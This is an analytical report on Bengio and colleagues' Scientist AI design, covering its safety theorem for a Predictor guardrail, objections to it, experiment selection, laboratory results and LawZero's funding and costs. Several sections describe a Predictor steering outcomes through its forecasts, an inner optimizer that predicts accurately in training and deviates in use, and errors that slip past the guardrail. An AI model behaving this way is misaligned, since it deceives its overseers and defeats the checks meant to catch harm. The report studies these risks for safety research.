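Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk. A marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor publishes a probability that the next step goes right, and any value from 25% to 75% becomes the true probability once published. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer one forecast in that range over another. A Predictor could steer the marker to +10 by publishing 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

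Left and right are mirror images in this world, so a consequence-invariant Predictor's forecasts of a right step at −5 and at +5 must add up to 100%. Steering to +10 fails this test because it gives 75% at both positions, but steering to 0 passes because it gives 75% at −5 and 25% at +5. A Predictor could also pass by pushing the marker towards +10 when it is on the right and towards −10 when it is on the left.

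In another example, the marker moves around a circle from a random starting point. No position is special, so a consequence-invariant Predictor can't steer towards any of them. Real harms seem closer to the 0 in the first example, because it is hard to think of an equally probable mirror image of "people can no longer shut the system down". Bengio and colleagues say that the protection depends on how many such alternatives exist and whether the system's language can express them. They call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it.

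The requirement also applies to the training process, not to the finished network, whose uneven errors will break the symmetry. In the random walk, it means training is no more likely to produce a Predictor that steers to +10 than one that steers to −10, provided the starting weights don't favour either. Outsiders can hardly test for this by questioning the Predictor, so developers would have to build it into the objective.

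### Ten thousand errors with one cause

To give a sense of scale, Bengio and colleagues imagine that the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and that the harm is severe damage to the health of 100 users. Each user has to receive 100 bad replies that the guardrail wrongly approves, which makes 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

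$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

Now suppose that one Predictor in a million has learned a false rule, such as "a sympathetic reply can't hurt anyone", and that this rule produces all 10,000 errors. The share is then at least one in a million, and remains so if the number of users rises to a million. One should expect shared causes of this kind in a neural network, because it uses the same weights for every query and tends to give similar answers to similar queries.

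Bengio and colleagues say the 1% is only illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the true share, whatever that is, so the tiny number is not evidence that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small.

The appendix has a more careful argument based on geometry. It represents a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with very many directions. The argument depends on what share of the arrow's squared length lies in the directions that matter for the harm. Suppose there are a million directions and 10,000 of them matter. If arrows point every way equally often, the share averages 1%, and at most about one arrow in 10^850 has a share of 2% or more. With 100 directions, of which one matters, the same formula is too weak to be useful, because it shows only that at most 82% of arrows reach 2%.

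So the argument depends heavily on how many independent ways the errors can vary. Bengio and colleagues estimate this as roughly the number of possible queries, which is enormous. But a network's errors can't vary in more independent ways than the network has weights, and most of the variation may lie in far fewer, since changing one weight alters the answers to many queries at once.

### Goals that nobody rewarded

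No independent review of the theorem seems to have appeared since July. The closest critiques concern earlier versions of the programme. For example, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a Scientist AI would have the same kind of alignment failures as agents.

For example, a network may have to learn to plan in order to forecast what a general or a chess player will do. It could then use that ability for a goal of its own. AI safety researchers call such a learned planner an inner optimizer. It might predict accurately throughout training, because training would change it if it predicted badly. It might then start to deviate from accurate prediction only when people use it.

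Bengio and colleagues reply that their objective never rewards a network for having such a goal, and that the Predictor has no memory between queries where it could store a plan. They also say a hidden planner would have to either appear in the Explainer's reasoning, where people can inspect it, or sustain a coordinated pattern of errors, which they argue is rare. They concede that a network may hold beliefs it never states, which is the unsolved part of eliciting latent knowledge.

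The lack of reward is an advantage over today's agents, which are scored on outcomes during training. The lack of memory helps less, because two copies of a program can carry out the same plan without communicating. An inner optimizer would be a single cause of many errors, so the calculation that assumes 10,000 independent errors can't rule it out. The remaining hope is that few networks at a given loss contain an inner optimizer, and that training doesn't favour those that do. Training might favour them if planning machinery is an efficient way to predict people and is easy to redirect. Nobody has measured how often that happens under this objective.

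### A prior that favours a hidden actor

Even a perfect copy of the posterior could mislead if the prior favoured the wrong theory. One such theory is that a strategic actor produces everything the system observes, and imitates the laws of physics until a moment it chooses. This theory fits all past data as well as the true one does. A prior that favours shorter theories might even prefer it, because it specifies an actor and leaves the details to the actor's choices.

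Bengio and colleagues answer that the posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being such an agent. If a theory that includes a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, they argue, people could discover it by asking the system to explain its data. They also expect the guardrail to become more cautious in that case, because the theory would predict harm.

That last point holds if the theory predicts the harm. The worse case is a theory that predicts a dangerous action will be harmless. Suppose the true theory predicts certain disaster, the actor theory predicts the usual risk of 0.1%, and the guardrail blocks any action that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.5 or more. The guardrail would approve the action only if the true theory had less than about 0.065% of the posterior. The actor theory would have to be more than 1,500 times as probable, so its description would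 have to be about 11 bits shorter. Averaging over theories therefore protects against an actor theory that is only slightly more probable than the true one. But 11 bits is a small difference between descriptions thousands of bits long, and nobody knows which theory would be shorter when written in a mixture of English, mathematics and code.

The safety argument from Bengio and colleagues assumes that the prior and the data are neutral. If that assumption is false, the theorem can't be used to detect the problem, because its measure of danger is based on the same mistaken posterior.

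A forum note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, raises a similar problem with the 2024 guardrail bound, which requires the true theory to be among those the system considers. Checking this for open-ended use would mean verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate, which a guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. The 2026 design has the same requirement. The theorem's inequality holds even when this requirement isn't met, but a Predictor that qualifies as safe could then still be harmful in reality.

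### Dangerous errors that cost almost nothing

Training works hardest to correct errors that raise the loss, but errors that matter to a guardrail can raise it very little. In the earlier example, an answer raises a risk from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the guardrail should block it. A Predictor that estimates the second figure as 0.15% calculates a rise in log-odds of only 0.41, so the guardrail lets the answer through. Under the log score, this mistake adds an average of 0.0006 to the loss per query. If a tenth of the training weight went to such queries and the Predictor made the same mistake on all of them, its average loss would rise by 0.00006. The Predictor would probably fall in the same loss band as Predictors that don't make the mistake.

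The theorem compares Predictors with the same loss, so it doesn't need the dangerous ones to have a higher loss. Bengio and colleagues argue that errors that barely raise the loss can occur in many places and in either direction, and that few patterns of such errors form a workable plan. But they acknowledge that the argument can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which Predictors can vary a lot while the loss hardly changes.

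This seems the most serious objection because it doesn't assume a planner or a strange prior. A Predictor that rounds every small risk down would make these errors, and its explanations would show no sign of scheming. Training must give weight to questions about harm, which should reduce the problem, but the paper doesn't specify how much weight would be enough.

### A test that can only refute

Bengio and colleagues propose a test of their claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small. Researchers would train many networks from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands of loss, especially those where training tends to end up. Finding many in one band would refute the claim.

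If 300 training runs produced no dangerous Predictor, that would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of runs produce one. A deliberate search can find rarer cases, but if it finds none, the searchers may just have looked in the wrong places. Certifying the claim would require either a mathematical argument for why so few runs produce a dangerous Predictor, or a reliable way to estimate rates far too low to measure by sampling.

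The test also requires researchers to recognize a dangerous Predictor, which by definition means comparing it with the exact posterior. They can do that in fictional worlds with 20 yes-or-no facts, where training thousands of small networks takes little compute. It would be useful to measure how often errors occur together. If two dangerous errors each appear in 1% of the trained networks and are independent, both should appear in 0.01%. If both appear in 0.5%, half the networks with one error also have the other, and the errors probably share a cause.

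Bengio and colleagues suggest another check, which bears on $C_{\text{bad}}$. Researchers would compare networks with similar loss and test whether anything that steers training, such as the size of the gradients, predicts which ones are dangerous. If something does, training could concentrate on the dangerous networks by accident.

### What the guarantee leaves out

LawZero says the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents built on the Predictor. Misuse may be the largest of these risks. Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that someone could simply remove the guardrail. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid accidental loss of control.

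The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, because it concerns harms that take many errors or very large ones. A single wrong answer about a drug dose can kill a patient, but the Predictor is still not dangerous in the formal sense if the total risk stays below $A_{\text{safe}}$.

The exclusion of agents is a more serious limitation, because a Predictor is easily turned into an agent. A commenter on LessWrong, discussing the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, pointed out that a program which rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone uses its ratings to choose moves. Bengio and colleagues would put the goal in the scaffold, where people can audit it. But a goal that people can audit may still be unsafe, and someone could still write a different scaffold, whatever is proved about training. Bengio told Wiblin that he was extending the mathematics to an agent, with a modified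 form of training that he believes would give the same kind of guarantee.

The theorem also covers only one Predictor at a time. If several Predictors respond to each other's forecasts, their combined effect could exceed the limit even if each one stays within it. Bengio and colleagues leave this case to future work.

None of this has to delay a useful system. Users can learn to trust a research tool by checking its predictions against withheld experiments, and a guardrail can make an existing agent safer if it catches harmful actions that other monitors miss. Developers already release AI systems based on tests alone, and a Scientist AI with no reward for influencing people could be a safer starting point even if nobody can bound $C_{\text{bad}}$. LawZero's first products may also start from pretrained language models, in which case the theorem would not cover them.

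The delay affects uses where tests can't settle whether the predictor is dangerous, above all guarding agents more capable than the people who check them. A developer who wanted a guarantee for that use would need a credible limit on both factors for a specific harm and a specific training method. More computing power will help researchers look for counterexamples, but establishing the limit requires a new result about how neural networks make correlated errors, and there is no basis yet for estimating when that will come.

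## Doing scientific work without an autonomous agent

Scientists can check a research tool more easily than a guardrail, because they can run an experiment and see whether the tool predicted the result. But a Scientist AI that passed such checks would still have to compete with AI agents that plan and carry out parts of research by themselves. How well it could compete depends on how much of the work is judging evidence rather than trying things out.

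### One turn of the research cycle

In the invented trial of compound C, the patients' blood pressure fell, and researchers want to know why. They propose explanations, choose an experiment, run it, analyse the results and revise their explanations. A Scientist AI could share this work with ordinary code and people as follows:

| Step | Predictor and Explainer | Added code | People or an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
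| Propose hypotheses | Suggest explanations and estimate their probabilities | Stores them and removes duplicates | Choose the question |
| Choose an experiment | Predict each experiment's results under each explanation | Lists experiments and ranks them | Weigh cost and ethics, and approve one |
| Run it | Estimate the risk of an accident | Controls automated instruments | Recruit patients, handle samples, repair equipment |
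| Analyse the results | Estimate what the results imply | Runs statistical programs and contextualizes the data | Look for mistakes |
| Revise | Update the probabilities and suggest new explanations | Adds the results to later queries | Decide whether to continue |

The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the code has to include each new result in the context of later queries. Revising an explanation then doesn't require retraining, because the Predictor answers the same question again, with more evidence.

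The design has no component for inventing experiments. Bengio and colleagues have the Explainer propose statements that might explain something, which is a different skill. Developers could train it to propose experiments too, or get a list from an ordinary language model. The Predictor could then rank the proposed experiments, but a poor list might leave out the best one.

### How much an experiment should teach

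The standard way to rank experiments is by expected information gain, the average amount by which an experiment will reduce uncertainty. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces the idea to a 1956 paper by Lindley. For an experiment $x$ with possible results $y$, and hypotheses $h$, it is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H\big(p(h)\big) - \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,H\big(p(h \mid x, y)\big)$$

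$H$ is entropy, measured here in bits. For two theories with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, it equals $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. It is 1 bit if the theories are equally likely and 0 if one is certain.

Suppose there are only two theories, that C works or that the patients ate less salt, and each has a probability of 50%. The researchers could give C to new patients in a hospital that controls their meals. Blood pressure would fall 90% of the time if C works, and 10% of the time if salt was the cause. Or they could ask the original patients what they ate. People remember meals badly, so the answers would point to an unchanged diet 60% of the time if C works, and 40% of the time if salt was the cause.

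The hospital test leaves one theory at 90% and the other at 10%, whatever the result. This lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, a gain of 0.531 bits of information. The survey leaves the theories at 60% and 40%, with an entropy of 0.971 bits, so it gains only 0.029 bits. The hospital test is therefore 18 times as informative, and it gives more information per dollar even if it costs ten times as much. A researcher who accepts the more likely theory after one hospital test will be right 90% of the time. Reaching the same accuracy would take about 40 independent tests as weak as the survey.

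These figures are accurate only if the probabilities behind them are. If the Predictor wrongly gave 99% to "C works", it would value the hospital test at 0.025 bits instead of 0.531, and might recommend something else. An overconfident system therefore gives wrong answers and also passes over the experiments that would correct them.

The calculation can also go wrong if the correct theory is missing from the list. For example, if blood pressure fell only because the patients joined the trial when their readings were temporarily high, researchers may learn very little from an experiment that distinguishes between C and salt.

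Another weakness is looking only one step ahead. Suppose that in a blinded trial, group A did better than group B, but the researchers don't know which group received treatment C. The group results alone give no information about whether C works, and neither does the code that identifies the groups, but together they may settle the question. A system that ranked single steps would value each at zero. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem and the amount of computation required, since the system has to average over all possible results and all the theories again after every experiment.

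With a good Predictor, the one-step calculation would take little compute. A yes-or-no experiment takes three queries: the probability of a positive result, the probability of the theory given a positive result, and the probability of the theory given a negative one. Ranking 1,000 such experiments would take 3,000 queries. Experiments with many possible results would need more.

### How well language models choose experiments

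Language models know a great deal of science, but they have done rather badly when simply asked to pick experiments. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests them in ten simulated environments, on subjects from predator and prey populations to moral dilemmas. The model runs up to ten experiments, predicts new results, and explains its findings to a second model that hasn't seen the experiments. All six models tested had trouble both choosing experiments and building theories.

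The models often predicted better when they weren't told what the environment represented. When they were told, they sometimes made a strong assumption and kept it even when the results contradicted it. Letting a model write and fit its own statistical programs didn't reliably help either, because it tended to choose programs that were too simple, such as a straight line for a curved relationship. The tests used models like GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current ones. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) found a similar problem. After giving models randomized results, it concluded that they weren't using experimental feedback to choose what to try next, and it suggested combining them with explicit methods for updating.

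More recent work supports that suggestion. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, collected 96,000 biological hypotheses that published data can confirm or refute, such as whether a drug makes a certain gene less active in a certain type of cancer cell. For each one, a language model receives up to 16 related results and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true.

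Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three times in four. But their probabilities were so badly calibrated that their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. An open model with 30 billion parameters was then trained to minimize penalties like the Brier score, and its most accurate version, Ibis0 (classifier), scored 0.177.

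To test experiment selection, the team hid the results of 16 experiments and let each system choose which to reveal. One system used Ibis0 to calculate expected information gain, with a second model to simulate possible results. Its first choice gained 0.155 bits on average, compared with 0.062 for the best model that picked an experiment directly and 0.023 for random choice. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when asked to pick directly, so good probabilities helped only when combined with the explicit calculation.

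The advantage is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the team measured all information gain using Ibis0's own probabilities. The system was only slightly better than Claude Opus 5 when measured by the probability of the correct answer, though it needed 30–40% fewer experiments than choosing at random.

Ibis0's skill also carried over poorly to new subjects. When Igoe and colleagues trained it on two of their three areas of biology and tested it on the third, it kept 26% to 70% of its performance on the Brier score. Its probabilities stayed roughly calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. A Scientist AI would have a much broader training set, but this result suggests that calibration doesn't replace knowledge of the field.

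*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) divides the work much as the Scientist AI design does. A language model proposes theories as equations but does not judge them. Ordinary statistical code weighs the theories against the data, roughly by Bayes' rule, and picks an experiment for which they predict different results. If even the best theory fits badly, the code prompts the language model for new ones.

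Murphy tested the system on simulated chemical reactions, diabetes patients and nerve cells. For the reactions, it started with three measurements and chose 22 more. It learned to predict the results of new experiments from less data than the other methods, including a language model that received the same data and predicted them directly. After 15 measurements, it had found the correct equation for a standard enzyme reaction, with an error of 0.002. But on a less common reaction, it settled on a wrong equation with an error of 0.115, compared with 0.018 for a rival program.

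This is good evidence for separating proposing theories from evaluating them. However, the statistical code could calculate how well each theory fits because the theories were small sets of equations. The Predictor would have to judge how well theories in ordinary language fit, and no such code exists for them.

One can also train a model to choose informative experiments directly, so that it doesn't have to calculate the expected information gain each time. Kriz and colleagues did this with the game Twenty Questions, rewarding a language model for the expected information gain of its questions. The model improved on categories it hadn't trained on and on a benchmark of medical conversations. But rewarding a model for reducing uncertainty gives it a goal, which the Scientist AI design tries to avoid. The safety argument for the Predictor wouldn't cover such a model, so the slower calculation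 fits the design better.

### What laboratories have confirmed

GFlowNets seem well suited to drug design, but early versions often proposed molecules that chemists couldn't easily make. *RGFN* (Koziarski, Rekesh and colleagues, 2024) solved this by having the network assemble molecules from a set of building blocks and chemical reactions. The molecules it can assemble far outnumber those in existing screening libraries and are cheap to synthesize.

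*Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors* (2026) reports that a new GFlowNet averaged 1.009 on a standard test, compared with 0.790 for an older one. These scores are computer estimates of how good a molecule is, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better drug. Laboratory hit rates for GFlowNets are still hard to find, so the best evidence comes from related methods.

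Swanson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SyntheMol-RL*, searched 46 billion easily made compounds for antibiotics against *Staphylococcus aureus*. Like a GFlowNet, their program favours building blocks in proportion to a learned value, although it trains by reinforcement learning. They made 79 of its compounds, and 13 were potent. An earlier version of the program produced no potent compounds, and a search that scored existing molecules one by one produced two. One of the new compounds stopped the growth of drug-resistant bacteria in infected wounds in mice. But the numbers are small, and one of the new program's two versions found 11 of the 13 potent compounds, while the other found only two.

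Designs from other generative models have also worked in laboratory tests. *Phenotypic AI-based design of cell-specific small molecule cytotoxics* describes a search for molecules that are toxic to particular types of cell. Of 45 designed molecules or close relatives of them, 20 had the intended effect, a much higher rate than in conventional screening. The research organization Biohub used its protein model ESMFold2 to design small proteins that attach to five targets involved in cancer and immunity. Between 36% and 88% of the designs worked, depending on the target. Scientists decide what to look for and which of the models' candidates to test.

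General-purpose models are now entering the same field. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that GPT-6.2 had designed small binding proteins by reasoning and writing code. A laboratory tested 322 candidates, and 35 bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). Of those 35, 18 bound to one target and only one bound to another.

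GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but a specialized model supplied the amino acid sequences and others helped select the candidates. According to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, OpenAI's head of life sciences research said key stages still need such models. Easier tasks had higher hit rates. When GPT-6 redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind their target, 128 of 182 versions still bound to it.

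Agents can also run the specialized models themselves. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview general instructions for designing binding proteins and left every design decision to them. Over one or two days, the agents read about each target, chose where on it the protein should attach, installed and ran open-source design programs, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. The agents succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements.

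| System | Who makes the design decisions | Laboratory result |
|---|---|---|
| SyntheMol-RL (antibiotics) | Scientists, using the program | 13 of 79 potent (16%) |
| ESMFold2 (small binding proteins) | Scientists, using the model | 36–88% attached, depending on target |
| GPT-6.2 (small binding proteins) | Researchers and several AI models | 35 of 322 attached (11%) |
| Claude agents (binding proteins) | The agents | 354 of 1,320 attached (27%) |

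These rates aren't directly comparable, because some targets are much easier than others and laboratories use different criteria for success. But they do show that a specialized model can have high hit rates without being an agent. The main advantage of Anthropic's agents is that they can do nearly all the design work without people. That matters because whether a Scientist AI is competitive depends partly on the cost of scientists' time.

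The agents' results also show the value of good ranking. Of the designs they ranked first, 49% attached, compared with 27% of all designs. A Predictor that ranked candidates even better could save a laboratory a lot of money without running any part of the project.

The standard to meet is much higher in mathematics, where checking an attempt takes almost no effort. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI solved one of the Millennium Problems this year, and Zitnik notes that programs have also improved results on problems that had been open for decades. Research agents have made less progress in biomedicine, where each test is slow.

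### Does science require acting?

Critics of the Scientist AI programme say that a system that can't act will fall behind one that can. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the general argument in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An agent can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run, so it can learn more efficiently than a system that waits for questions. Customers also usually want a job done rather than just advice on how to do it.

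*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* applies this to science and adds the theoretical objection that a system can't work out which causal model is correct, however much data it has, unless it takes actions or makes causal assumptions. For example, suppose that 70% of people who take C have normal blood pressure, compared with 30% of those who don't. C may work, or people who look after their health may be more likely to take it and would have had normal blood pressure anyway. Both explanations fit the data, and a million more records of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them.

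An experiment in which researchers decide by coin flip who takes C would help distinguish the two explanations. The difference should remain if the first explanation is right and disappear if the second is. Murphy makes the same point about models with hidden mechanisms, which passive data usually can't distinguish.

This shows that somebody has to act, but it doesn't have to be the AI. The scientific literature reports the results of a vast number of experiments, and a system can learn from a coin flip that somebody else made. The Predictor's conditional probabilities can cover causal claims, such as the probability that C lowers blood pressure given the results of a randomized trial, although the critique objects that they describe only associations. The Predictor can also predict what would happen if someone took an action, as it has to when it serves as a guardrail.

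A commenter on the critique defended causal assumptions, pointing out that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The critic replied that a system relying on this would only index existing knowledge. That is too pessimistic, because combining old experiments can answer questions that none of them answered alone. One trial might show that C blocks an enzyme, and another that people born without the enzyme have low blood pressure.

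Existing records still have large gaps. They cover only what people have tried, and failed experiments often go unpublished. The records can also mislead if doctors chose treatments for reasons they didn't write down. Nobody has tested a newly invented molecule, so at some point someone has to run a new experiment.

Bengio's programme includes a proposal for that stage too. Jain and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed in 2023 that GFlowNets could represent many possible causal models at once and use them to estimate the information gain of an experiment. Scientists would then run the highest-ranked experiments. Bengio later wants to build an agent from the Predictor. He told 80,000 Hours that it would choose actions likely to meet both the user's goal and a safety goal. Nobody has shown that such an agent would match ordinary ones.

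### Where a tool can keep up

How much human review slows a tool down depends mainly on how long each experiment takes. If a laboratory test takes 14 days and a scientist spends one day reviewing the system's recommendation, the cycle takes about 7% longer, which hardly matters. But if a computer can check an attempt in one second and a person takes ten minutes to approve the next, the cycle takes 601 seconds instead of one, which would make the tool useless.

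Bengio's approach is therefore most convincing for choosing between expensive experiments, interpreting clinical trials and reviewing conflicting evidence, where scientists already have to approve and carry out much of the work. Zitnik also envisages scientists choosing the experiments, while AI keeps checking hypotheses against the results. A well-calibrated Predictor could be more useful here than a faster agent that often recommends the wrong experiment.

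The critics are right about work that depends on many quick attempts, such as searching for proofs, writing simulations and getting an unfamiliar instrument to work. Current agents are very good at learning from such attempts. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments.

A Scientist AI could recover some of this speed if code ran a loop of harmless checks without asking for approval. For example, the code could send proposed proofs to a proof checker until one passed. This would give the system some agency, but its actions would stay limited as long as it could only submit proofs. Extending the loop to a chemistry robot would require much stronger safeguards.

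Another option is to let an ordinary agent do the work while the Predictor supervises it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes this arrangement for software, where an agent proposes a change and the Predictor forecasts its consequences, alongside independent checks and controls. In a laboratory, the agent could plan and run the experiments while the Predictor estimated their risks and what researchers would probably learn from them. This would keep most of the agent's speed, but the agent might still have hidden goals.

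Developers can cheaply test how well a system chooses experiments by hiding published results, as Igoe and colleagues did, provided the test covers fields absent from training. They should also compare the system's predicted information gain with its actual gain. A single surprising result can increase uncertainty, but over many experiments the averages should match. If the system predicts an average gain of 0.5 bits per experiment and the actual average is 0.2, its rankings of experiments aren't trustworthy.

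Developers would have to run new experiments to show that a Scientist AI is competitive. They could give a scientist using a Scientist AI the same targets, budget and outside laboratory as a research agent, then count each side's hits and hours of human work. To reliably tell a hit rate of 27% from one of 20%, they would need to test about 570 designs from each side, and more if designs for the same target tend to succeed or fail together.

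With a good Predictor, most of the software for ranking experiments would be ordinary engineering. Planning several experiments ahead is harder because the number of possible sequences grows quickly. With 1,000 experiments to choose from, there are about a billion sequences of three. Existing methods can plan ahead in small problems, but open-ended research probably needs better ones. A guarded agent that ran its own experiments would also need its own safety case, and making that case is a research problem.

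## Scaling up and estimating the years

LawZero hasn't published results from a trained Predictor of any size, so any estimate of when a Scientist AI could compete with today's agents has to start from LawZero's plans, its funding and the gaps in the design.

### Two tracks of experiments

Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours in April 2026. In the first, LawZero trains small models from scratch with the Scientist AI objective and contextualized data. These models would have fewer than 10 billion weights, about the size that university groups can afford, and LawZero would compare each with an ordinary open model of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, LawZero continues training a much larger open model with the new objective and data. Bengio would probably start from a base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't yet gone through reinforcement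 learning.

The small models can show whether the approach works. A model with 8 billion weights won't match frontier models, but if it is more honest than its conventionally trained counterpart and equally capable, the improvement must come from the objective and the data format. A series of models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion weights would be more useful than a single comparison, because it would show whether any loss of capability grows or shrinks with size.

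Fine-tuning a strong model tests whether it can become more honest without becoming less capable. Bengio hopes that scores on deception tests will improve as the fine-tuning continues. That improvement might persuade a company to try the guardrail. It wouldn't prove that the model had lost any goals it had picked up from imitating people, because the fine-tuning might suppress them only in situations like those in the tests.

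Fine-tuning also loses the formal guarantee, which relies on dangerous networks being very rare before training. Bengio and colleagues argue this only for networks with random weights, but a pretrained model can already plan, persuade and write code. If one in 100 such models were dangerous and training could raise that share a hundredfold, the theorem's upper limit on the share after training would be 100%. LawZero might also start many runs from the same downloaded model, which could all inherit the same flaw.

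### Why a falling score may not mean lost ability

LawZero has already had trouble measuring capability. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most open models lose points on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects that the models are overfitted to the benchmarks and that their original scores therefore overstated their abilities.

Suppose an open model scores 80% before fine-tuning and 73% afterwards. The seven lost points could reflect real ability or just practice on similar questions. LawZero could find out by fine-tuning a second copy on the same documents for the same number of steps, but with ordinary next-word prediction. If that copy drops to 74%, the new objective accounts for only about one point. Questions written after the original model's release would also help, since its developers can't have trained on them. But a one-point difference is hard to detect,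 because chance alone can easily produce a gap of two or three points on 1,000 questions.

Other groups' results suggest that fine-tuning can preserve most abilities, but doesn't do so automatically. FirstPrinciples trained an open model with 8 billion weights to check its own reasoning, and the model's scores rose slightly on some tasks and fell slightly on others. Thomson Reuters (2026), which adapted open models for professional work, warns that specialization is especially likely to weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. The company explicitly trained its models to keep their general abilities and largely succeeded, though Thomson Reuters–Imperial, its research partnership with Imperial College London, reports that coding still got slightly worse. LawZero wants to change what a model's output means, from "someone would write this" to "this is probably true". That change could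 disturb existing abilities more than training for a profession does.

### The money so far

Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero started with US$30 million in June 2025 and had more than US$35 million by August. Eight months later, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that philanthropic funding was at about the same level and that talks with governments would soon bring the total into the hundreds of millions.

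That largely happened. In July 2026, Nvidia donated computing resources, though LawZero didn't say how much. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (roughly US$215 million) (LawZero, 2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's part at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million, which add up to slightly more than the announced maximum. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computers in Canada.

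Bengio thinks hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept. He expects a full-scale model trained from scratch to cost billions. LawZero would have to use its early results to raise that money from companies, governments or donors.

### What a full-scale run would cost

Leading companies rarely publish what a training run costs, but a rough calculation is possible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. Assume that a frontier-size model uses 1 trillion weights on each token and trains on 100 trillion tokens. That makes

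$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{14} = 6 \times 10^{26}$$

operations. Assume also that a chip such as Nvidia's B200 performs 10^15 useful operations per second and rents for $4 an hour. The run then takes 167 million chip-hours, or about 70,000 chips for 100 days, and costs about $670 million. The best models of late 2026 may have needed several times as many operations.

Besides the final run, a project has to pay for failed attempts and smaller experiments. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical Report* gives an idea of how much these add. A team of at most three dozen people adapted an open model with 397 billion weights in three months, using no more than 368 B200 chips at a time. The final run cost less than $450,000. At $4 per chip-hour, running all 368 chips for three months would cost $3.2 million, about seven times as much.

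Applying the same ratio to models trained from scratch gives these estimates:

| Model trained from scratch | Final run | Including experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | $0.8 million | $6 million |
| 100 billion weights, 20 trillion tokens | $13 million | $90 million |
| 1 trillion weights, 100 trillion tokens | $670 million | $4.7 billion |

Bengio's figure of "billions" therefore looks about right. The $35 million from philanthropy, spent entirely on computing, would have paid for about 5% of the largest final run. If half of the September money goes to computing, LawZero can afford the model in the middle row, which is more than ten times as large as those it plans to train first. It could fine-tune a large open model for far less, so money is no longer the main obstacle on that track.

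### Whether each run costs more than an ordinary one

Bengio doesn't expect a Scientist AI to cost much more to train than an ordinary model of the same size. It would use the same kinds of network and the same training algorithm, and only the objective and the data format would change. The table assumes he is right. But the new design adds three kinds of work.

**Converting the data.** A labelling model has to read every document and rewrite it in contextualized form. Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per weight, compared with six for training. If the new version is a third longer than the original, the conversion takes about 0.8 times as much compute as an ordinary training run, multiplied by the ratio of the labeller's size to the Predictor's. That is 80% of the training compute for an 8-billion-weight Predictor with a labeller of equal size, but only about 2% for a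 trillion-weight Predictor with a 30-billion-weight labeller. Later runs can reuse the converted data. The longer text also increases training compute by about a third, unless the format is very compact.

People would have to do little of this work. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers can decide whether a whole database counts as verified, without checking each statement in it.

**Sampling explanations** could take much more computation. Learning from a claim takes six operations per weight for each token of the claim. The Predictor also has to estimate whether the claim is true, which takes another six if it reads the claim again. If an Explainer of the same size then adds three statements as long as the claim, writing them takes six operations and learning from them takes 18. The total is 36, six times as many as learning from the claim alone, before counting the Explainer's own training.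 If the Explainer adds statements to only one record in ten, the average falls to 14.4, or 2.4 times as many.

An ordinary frontier model needs similar computation, because it writes huge amounts of reasoning during reinforcement learning. A Scientist AI would skip that stage, so the Explainer might replace this computation instead of adding to it. Whether it does depends on how many statements the Explainer needs per record, which LawZero can measure on its small models.

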